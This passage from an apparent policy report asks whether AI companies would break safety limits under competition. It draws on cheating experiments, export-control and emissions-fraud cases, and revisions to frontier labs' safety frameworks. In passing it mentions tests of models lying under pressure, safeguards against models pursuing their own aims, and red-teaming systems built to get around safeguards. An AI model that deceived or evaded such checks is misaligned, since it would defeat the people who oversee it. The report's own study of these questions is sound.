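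### Cheating in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign pressure at random, which removes most doubts about cause and effect. In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (Schwieren and Weichselbaumer, 2007), 65 students in Barcelona solved computer mazes for half an hour and reported how many they had finished. Half earned 30 cents a maze. The others competed in groups of six, in which the winner earned €1.80 a maze and the rest got only the €3 fee for turning up. Software secretly recorded what the students actually did.

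Without competition, 37.5 per cent of students cheated, compared with 42.4 per cent under competition, a difference that could easily be chance. The average exaggeration rose from 1.3 mazes to 2.9, but that result was only marginally significant. The clearest change was among students who had solved fewer mazes than the median, who cheated more under competition, while the better players did not. That finding is suggestive at best, because there were so few students and several ways of dividing them.

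It does fit the other evidence, though. New garages responded most strongly to nearby competitors, and companies far behind their industry were the most likely to have irregular accounts. The company most tempted to break an AI limit may therefore be one that is behind its competitors. The temptation depends heavily on the kind of limit. A ceiling on capability lets a weaker company catch up legally until it reaches the ceiling, but a rule that makes everyone advance at the same speed would leave a company in third place with no lawful way to overtake.

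*Whatever it takes to win* (2016), by Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, reports one study of existing records and several experiments. It found more unsportsmanlike behaviour, deception and willingness to use unethical negotiating tactics against rivals than against other competitors. Kilduff, Galinsky and Gallo describe rivalry as a relationship that builds up over repeated, evenly matched contests. Some leaders of AI companies have histories like this. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it, and Musk helped to found OpenAI before competing with it.

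*Going for it on fourth down* (2018) points out that participants in the earlier rivalry research risked little by cheating, and finds that rivalry also makes people take more risks. If that holds for executives, a penalty large enough to deter a company from breaching a limit when it faces an ordinary competitor might not deter it when it faces a long-standing rival.

Unlike the experiments above, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), by Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, includes a danger that threatens everyone. Students in groups of six received €40 each and could pay part of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, everyone in the group risked losing whatever they had kept. When the chance of loss was 90 per cent, half of the groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, one group in ten did,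 and at 10 per cent none did.

A greater shared danger produced more restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but half of the groups still missed the target when loss was nearly certain. Unlike AI companies, the students knew the exact target and risk. The game also offered no prize for finishing ahead of the others, which is the main reason to hurry in Gan's racing model.

### Simulated AI races

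The game *Intelligence Rising* simulates an AI race in which teams play governments and AI companies that invest in research, negotiate and respond to crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years by people ranging from students to government officials. It reports that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments.

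That last observation is the closest to an unsanctioned breach, but the games don't show how often one would happen. The paper relies on what the facilitators noticed and remembered, and it doesn't compare games with more and less competition. The facilitators also designed the world in which the players acted, and players faced no real-world consequences for causing a catastrophe. The games are more useful for identifying how an agreement might fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

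*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists on 24 risks. On average, they gave competitive pressure to release unsafe AI a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The survey shows that experts take this pressure seriously, but it doesn't measure how companies behave under it.

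### From garages to AI companies

The percentages in these studies can't be converted into the probability of a breach by an AI company. For example, pressure raised injury rates by about 12 per cent across thousands of workplaces. If an AI company had a 2 per cent chance of breaking a limit in a normal year, the same relative increase would make it 2.24 per cent, but nobody knows the starting figure. There are too few frontier companies, making too few decisions of this size, to estimate it from experience.

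The stakes in these studies were also much smaller. A lenient garage gained a few years of one driver's repair business, and a student gained a few euros. A company that expected to gain billions from a month's lead might respond much more strongly than these averages suggest, but it would also have far more to lose than a garage that was likely to close anyway.

Closer scrutiny should help, but general attention is a poor substitute for checking the specific conduct a rule covers. Auditors, analysts, regulators and journalists watched the large public companies in the study by Dyck and colleagues, yet most of the companies' frauds seem to have escaped notice. The garages had much less supervision, but one technical change to the test stopped competition from affecting the results for newer cars. An AI company could likewise be famous without anyone outside it knowing how its chips are used.

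The biggest difference is probably whether the breach is deliberate. Caskey and Ozel think managers chasing a target stop paying attention to safety, so workers get hurt although nobody chose to hurt them. A company can't greatly exceed a compute cap through inattention, because a run that large takes months of planning and the cooperation of many employees. It could easily drift into smaller breaches, such as counting one run as two, cutting short a safety test or letting researchers use a new model before the waiting period ends. The workplace evidence applies much better to these breaches than to a deliberate decision to train a forbidden model.

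## Cases of companies that broke arms, export and safety rules

Companies have deliberately broken rules that their governments thought vital to national security, for contracts worth far less than a lead in AI would be. Unlike statistical studies of misconduct, court cases and official inquiries show who made some of those decisions and what those people told the authorities.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

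During the Cold War, Japan, the United States and most NATO countries agreed not to sell militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. They listed the forbidden goods through a committee called CoCom. CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish anyone, so each member enforced the lists under its own law, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989). The lists included milling machines with more than two axes of movement, which could shape quieter submarine propellers.

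Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, turned to the Soviet market in 1975 after the oil shock cut demand for its products. In 1981 it agreed to sell a Soviet trade organisation four nine-axis machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers to control them. The Spectator (1987) reported that Kongsberg had narrowly avoided bankruptcy several times.

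Lawyers hired by Toshiba Corporation concluded that the sale was "authorized at the highest level" of Toshiba Machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. The Tokyo District Court, in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), found that the company had suppressed objections with its executives' consent. The court convicted two managers, neither of whom was seeking personal profit. One had disliked the plan but did the technical work because his superiors told him to, and the other was worried about falling Soviet orders.

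Some employees defended the sale by saying that companies in other countries were breaking the rules too. Norwegian police did later find that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 control devices between 1974 and 1984, mostly through other European companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

Japan's trade ministry allowed the export because Toshiba Machine described the machines as a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity utility. A background paper published by the National Academies describes a licensing system that relied on exporters to tell the truth. The ministry's legal position was also weak, since a court had ruled in 1969 that it had no authority to block exports on CoCom's grounds. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that ministry staff had advised the company on how to evade the rules. That remains an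 allegation, and the court in the Toshiba Machine case said the company had exploited the officials' trust.

An employee of the trading firm that arranged the deal reported it to CoCom, allegedly after trying to extract money for keeping quiet. The ministry investigated in 1986, but Toshiba Machine's staff destroyed documents and lied, and the ministry closed the case. It opened a second investigation only after an American newspaper published the story in March 1987, almost six years after the false application. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) also gives another account, in which the Pentagon worked out what had happened after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

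By then the three-year time limit for prosecuting anyone over the sale of the machines had passed, so the court could convict only for later shipments of parts and software. It fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about one two-thousandth of the price of the four machines, and gave the managers suspended sentences. The ministry's one-year ban on the company's exports to communist countries cost it an estimated $100 million or more. The company's president and the two top executives of its parent resigned, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

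Pentagon officials estimated that regaining the lost advantage would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. But the military damage is less certain than the breach. American authorities gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

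From August 1984, West German companies needed a licence to export equipment suitable for making highly toxic compounds, but not to export the know-how. German engineers could legally help build a chemical weapons plant abroad.

Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, who ran the chemical company Imhausen-Chemie, accepted a $150 million contract for a supposed pharmaceutical plant at Rabta in Libya that was in fact a poison gas factory. Time's *West Germany The Wages of Death* reports that he admitted realising this soon afterwards, and that he set up a dummy company in Hong Kong and made $12 million in profit. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas* reports instead that he kept insisting the plant was for medicines. His chief chemist, Eugen Lang, admitted in court that he had known about the poison gas since 1986, and gave up a bonus of 225,000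 marks from the project. The reports on the trials mention no financial crisis at the company, and the profit seems to have been a sufficient motive.

West German officials had far more warning than the Japanese ministry. The federal government listed the warnings in a report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1989). In April 1980 its foreign intelligence service reported that Libya was developing a chemical weapons plant with German help. In July 1985 the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that named Imhausen and mentioned Libya as the real destination. The tip also noted that the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel, a possible sign of poison gas. The licensing office found no applications from Imhausen in its files, and the intelligence service replied that glass pipes proved nothing. Customs investigators did not take up the case until the summer of 1988.

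The government said it had never tolerated the exports, even tacitly, and that the earlier tips were too vague to act on. In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, the American senator Jesse Helms (1989) argued from the same chronology that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. The chronology clearly shows neglect, but it doesn't prove that anyone approved the exports. The entry most embarrassing to the government is an intelligence report that Salzgitter, a company owned by the German state, had supplied a plan of the plant.

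American officials pressed the West German government throughout 1988, and *The New York Times* put the story on its front page on January 1, 1989. Two weeks later, German customs still could not prove an illegal export. Police arrested Hippenstiel-Imhausen in May, and in 1990 a court sentenced him to five years in prison for breaking export law and evading taxes. Lang was sentenced to 16 months and another engineer to 14 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. Germany then made it a crime for its citizens to help develop chemical weapons, at home or abroad.

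### ZTE

American export law also applies to American components after they leave the country. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, therefore needed American licences to sell Iran networks that contained them. It sold the networks without licences, which helped it win contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the US Justice Department.

In an internal document from 2011, ZTE's senior managers discussed the risk under American export law and proposed using other companies as intermediaries to hide ZTE's role. ZTE paused shipments to Iran after Reuters exposed its business there in 2012, then resumed them the next year while under American investigation. Employees deleted records and misled ZTE's own outside lawyers. American prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering any of this.

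In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of it suspended. It told the Commerce Department that it would dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. It dismissed the four. It assured the department that it had punished the other 35, but it had not reprimanded them and paid nearly all of them their full bonuses.

In April 2018, after learning the truth, the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and within a month it said it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business. The department lifted the ban in July. In return, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-appointed compliance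 monitors for ten years.

Even after a billion-dollar settlement, ZTE failed to withhold a few dozen bonuses, but the ban that cut off its suppliers brought it to a halt within weeks. The ban lasted only three months, which supports the earlier worry that governments won't sustain the heaviest sanctions against a large enough company.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's engineers broke US emissions rules because they could not meet the company's sales goal lawfully. Volkswagen wanted to sell many more diesels in the United States, which was introducing stricter limits on nitrogen oxides for cars sold from 2007. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that detected official emissions tests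 and ran the pollution controls properly only during those tests.

Some employees objected that autumn. At a November meeting, a senior manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive when the scandal broke, has denied any part in the fraud.

American regulators approved the cars based on laboratory tests and did not know the software existed. European officials had known for years that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but that gap also had innocent explanations.

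In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. It confessed to cheating in 2015, when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American penalties under a 2017 agreement, and several employees went to prison. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion in all.

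Something similar could happen under a compute limit if executives told their researchers to match a rival's new model without exceeding the cap. If the researchers couldn't do it, they would have to say so or disguise a run that exceeded the cap.

### How small departures become normal

Some breaches are less deliberate. People depart slightly from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they come to treat the departure as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* for this while studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more tolerable.

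*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this drift with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the gain from a breach against the cost, as in Becker's condition. The paper identifies four mechanisms behind the drift. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution. Past success gives false assurance. Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers gradually lose their independence.

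When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing responded by updating its 737 to make the 737 MAX. This was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The update's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

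Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled concerns about the process from the agency's own engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the flight-control software MCAS responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly forcing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

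Drift explains only part of what went wrong at Boeing. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them the following year. A company can get into a dangerous position without intending to and then have a reason to hide it.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are at work in AI companies. Competition puts the burden on those who want to delay a release, and when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, it becomes harder to demand more of the next one. Safety teams may report findings but lack the power to act on them. The companies also write the safety rules, run the tests and decide what to do about the results, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing certifying its own aircraft.

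They acknowledge that their evidence would look much the same if companies were learning from experience. They suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings, which would point to learning, or after competitors' moves, which would point to normalization. They also concede that AI developers think about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. Because they chose their historical cases from well-documented disasters, the cases can't show how often drift ends badly.

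Rules that allow exceptions are especially vulnerable to drift. Suppose a company must wait 14 days before using a new model for its own research, and on day 12 a manager lets one team use it to fix an urgent bug. If nothing goes wrong, the next request will be harder to refuse, and it may come on day 8. After a year, staff may no longer think of the wait as fixed, even though no one decided to abandon it.

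### Restricted chips in China

The closest AI case involves chip exports. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers want more of these chips than they can legally buy, so smuggling them can be profitable.

Hao Global, a small Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. The owner and others had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the pleas in December, on the same day that President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

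Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and never knowingly diverted a chip. He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, at the level of "our customers' customers' customer", but no court has tested his account.

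Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, has been accused of smuggling chips, but the accusations are unproved. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Chips often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, and when Nvidia's staff tried to inspect the shipments, they "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang also acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive that he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government.

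In opening statements at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, before Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had answered any questions, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors about sales to China. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using restricted chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Both statements appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

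A compute limit depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are, but the manufacturer says it loses track of some of them after two or three sales. Nobody in this case broke a limit on training.

### Did the companies expect their governments to approve?

Toshiba Machine and Imhausen hid their exports from their own governments, presumably because they did not expect approval. They seem to have expected, reasonably, that officials would not look closely. The defendants in the Toshiba case argued that European governments interpreted the same rules far more leniently, and the Reagan administration said in a September 1987 statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the real problem was allied governments' weak controls.

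Kongsberg was state-owned, but it misled Norway's trade ministry about what its computers were for, so state ownership did not amount to permission. That ownership may have made the investigation less thorough. King's College London notes that investigators were reluctant to investigate further because of the company's links to the state.

ZTE had the best reason to expect sympathy at home, because it was breaking American law and China objected to unilateral American sanctions. The Chinese government did help when the ban threatened to destroy the company. A Chinese company that broke an AI limit China had signed would be in a position much closer to Toshiba Machine's, though its managers might still hope that their government would protect a national champion from foreign penalties. American managers could have similar hopes if they had just seen the White House relax an export rule that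 others had been taken to court for breaking.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Breach began | Became public | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | 1981 | 1987 | An employee of the trading firm, then the press |
| Imhausen-Chemie | 1984 | 1989 | American intelligence, then the press |
| ZTE | 2010 | 2012 | The press |
| Volkswagen | 2008 | 2015 | University researchers |

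Routine checks by the responsible regulator exposed none of these four breaches. Regulators relied on what the companies told them or on a test the company could recognise, and the companies lied or cheated. Most kept lying after an investigation began. Lying got Toshiba Machine's first investigation closed and gave ZTE time for two more years of illegal shipments. An AI regulator that relied on a company's own compute records could be deceived in the same way.

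People inside Toshiba Machine and Volkswagen objected before the machines shipped or the cars went on sale. Their managers overruled them, and the authorities heard nothing from them for years. Many who took part gained little personally and were following instructions, so penalizing only the company might not have changed what they did.

Financial trouble is a less consistent feature of these cases. Toshiba Machine needed orders and Kongsberg had come close to bankruptcy, but Volkswagen was one of the world's largest carmakers and ZTE was expanding. In all four cases, the law barred the company from pursuing a valuable opportunity.

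We can't infer from these similarities how often companies under pressure break the rules, because only discovered breaches are recorded. Dyck and colleagues estimate that two thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, so many cases could be missing. Companies that resisted the same pressure are even harder to find. No court or inquiry had reason to write about Mazda, for example, which also wanted to sell diesels in America but in 2014 postponed the launch, saying it needed more time to combine fuel economy with the performance it wanted.

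The delays in the table are also biased. They range from two to seven years, but the typical delay is probably longer because the table can't include breaches that nobody discovers.

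## How AI companies have kept or changed their own safety commitments

Several AI companies have set limits for themselves and later found them expensive to keep. Their responses are the closest thing to a direct test of how they would treat a binding cap, although a company can lawfully change its own commitments, unlike the Japanese export law that applied to Toshiba Machine.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

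Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) called it a public commitment that would evolve over time. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous their abilities were, and set safeguards against misuse and theft for each level. Anthropic's announcement acknowledged that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, and the company gave the British government the same assurance in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

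The safety commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. This exception was in a footnote, while the opening of the May 2025 version still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

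Anthropic kept the promise the first time it was tested. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good case that its newest model was safe from misuse by novices seeking chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include separate models, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The work involved teams across the company, and customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky says he believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without the policy. He led the policy's later rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, so his account isn't independent, though parts of it are unflattering to the company.

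Anthropic relaxed some of its rules shortly before they took effect. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On May 14, eight days before it released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but a standard offers little protection against commercial pressure if the company can narrow it a week before a launch.

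### The promise removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added research projects and better monitoring of its own AI development. Stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, became recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

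The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) also gave some reasons that had less to do with rivals. It reported that models had approached its thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Slower studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments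 to act, but the ambiguous evidence was not persuasive enough, and American politics had turned against regulation. The company also doubted that any company could reach the highest security levels alone. RAND, an American research institute, had described its top security level as "currently not possible".

Gan's racing model only partly supports the argument from competition, because restraint by one company still does some good in the model. But it assumes that all companies are equally careful, and Anthropic believes it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. If Anthropic is right, a pause by Anthropic could make the industry more dangerous. Every company has an interest in believing it is more careful than its rivals, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it is.

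Barkett and colleagues distinguish between learning from safety findings and reacting to competitors. That distinction is hard to apply here because Anthropic gave both kinds of reason. It changed its tests because it had learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, but its decision to stop promising to pause depended much more on what competitors might do.

### Pressure on the measurements

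Karnofsky describes how the old promise affected decisions inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but thought Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls.

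On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

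Anthropic has since narrowed the new threshold twice. In April it specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not count unless AI's overall capabilities also advanced twice as fast. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed while overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools double it, the pace is unchanged and the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has found this hard to define. Each change has a sensible rationale, but all of them allow more capable models before stricter measures apply.

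| Date | Main changes to Anthropic's policy | Effect on its obligations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of three; adds reports on capabilities and safeguards | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Adds capability thresholds; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
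| February 2026 | Removes the promise to pause; adds regular reports on overall risk | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic remains free to pause | Slightly looser |
| April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold again; limits who sees full risk reports; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

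### When Anthropic would still wait for rivals

An appendix to the new policy sets out two situations in which Anthropic will still delay development. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

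This list does not include a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is the closest it comes to saying how it would behave under a common rule. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and the company admits it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. The promise would mean much more if inspectors could vouch for all the companies.

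### Defenders and critics

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They thought Anthropic could either pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was honest and because Anthropic would now publish risk reports every three to six months, including on its riskiest internal models. They had never thought a pause likely. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. On that view, an unrealistic promise mostly distorts the company's assessment of risk.

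Critics answer that a promise can be useful even if a company would be reluctant to keep it. Breaking it would embarrass the company and might bring in regulators, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would get less attention. Williams and Freund accept this point and also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies the main change as Anthropic no longer committing to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one.

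Anthropic is partly to blame for the loss of trust. Karnofsky concedes that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. When a company promises to obey a future limit, a government should check the footnotes for conditions that would release the company from the promise.

The softer system of non-binding goals has produced some results. One of Anthropic's goals was to build a system that could find ways around the company's safeguards as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal also helped Anthropic sell its models safely, so meeting it is little evidence that the company would hold back when that would reduce sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15,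 2027* (2026) reports that the company next plans a policy framework on the pace of development.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other companies had written similar exceptions before Anthropic removed its promise. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presents its measures as recommendations for the industry and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

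OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, but the public notice would let regulators and competitors see that it had used the clause.

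Meta's 2025 framework assigns a model to the higher risk levels according to how far it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. If another company has already released something equally dangerous, Meta's model may no longer be unique, so a rival's careless release could loosen Meta's limit without any change to the text. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits in its August 2025 framework. One of them allowed release if a model lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure, which is so loose that a company would seldom need an exception to it.

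Clauses like these make each company's standards depend on its rivals' conduct. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk model without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, and the others could then cite that release as a reason to relax their own standards. The most reckless company can therefore end up setting the standard for everyone. A binding limit would need to explicitly rule out a rival's violation as an excuse and provide another remedy, such as a quick investigation.

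### How companies scored on the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani broke each commitment into specific items and scored the companies on whether published evidence showed they had done what they promised.

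OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, against an average of 53. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, the eight in the second group averaged 44, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13. The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

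The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, even though there are good reasons not to describe defences in detail. A company could also score well on claims that nobody has checked. None of the commitments required a company to stop training, so the study can't show how companies behave when keeping a promise threatens their position in a race. It does show that governments often can't tell from public information whether a company has kept even a promise that is fairly easy to keep.

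### Missed deadlines, disputed readings and hidden departures

Some broken commitments are minor and openly admitted. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its lapses during the first year of its safety policy. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In three of the four cases listed, its response included rewriting or clarifying the rule. None of this seems dangerous, and a company that reports a three-day delay is probably not hiding much. Still, deadlines can loosen through small revisions like these, as when Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six.

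Other companies missed deadlines they had announced publicly. At the May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. xAI published only a draft in time, and it took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

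Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the first release experimental, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. No official body had the authority to decide whether Google had violated the Seoul commitments.

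California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. California's justice department would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

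OpenAI both wrote the rule and explained what it meant. A judge could decide who was right, but the model was already on sale, and the maximum fine was $1 million. Under a treaty or statute, companies would not write the rules, but they would still know far more than the regulator about how the rules applied to their models.

The European Commission has had even less time to make findings under the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them with fines only from August 2026. Some companies objected in advance. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

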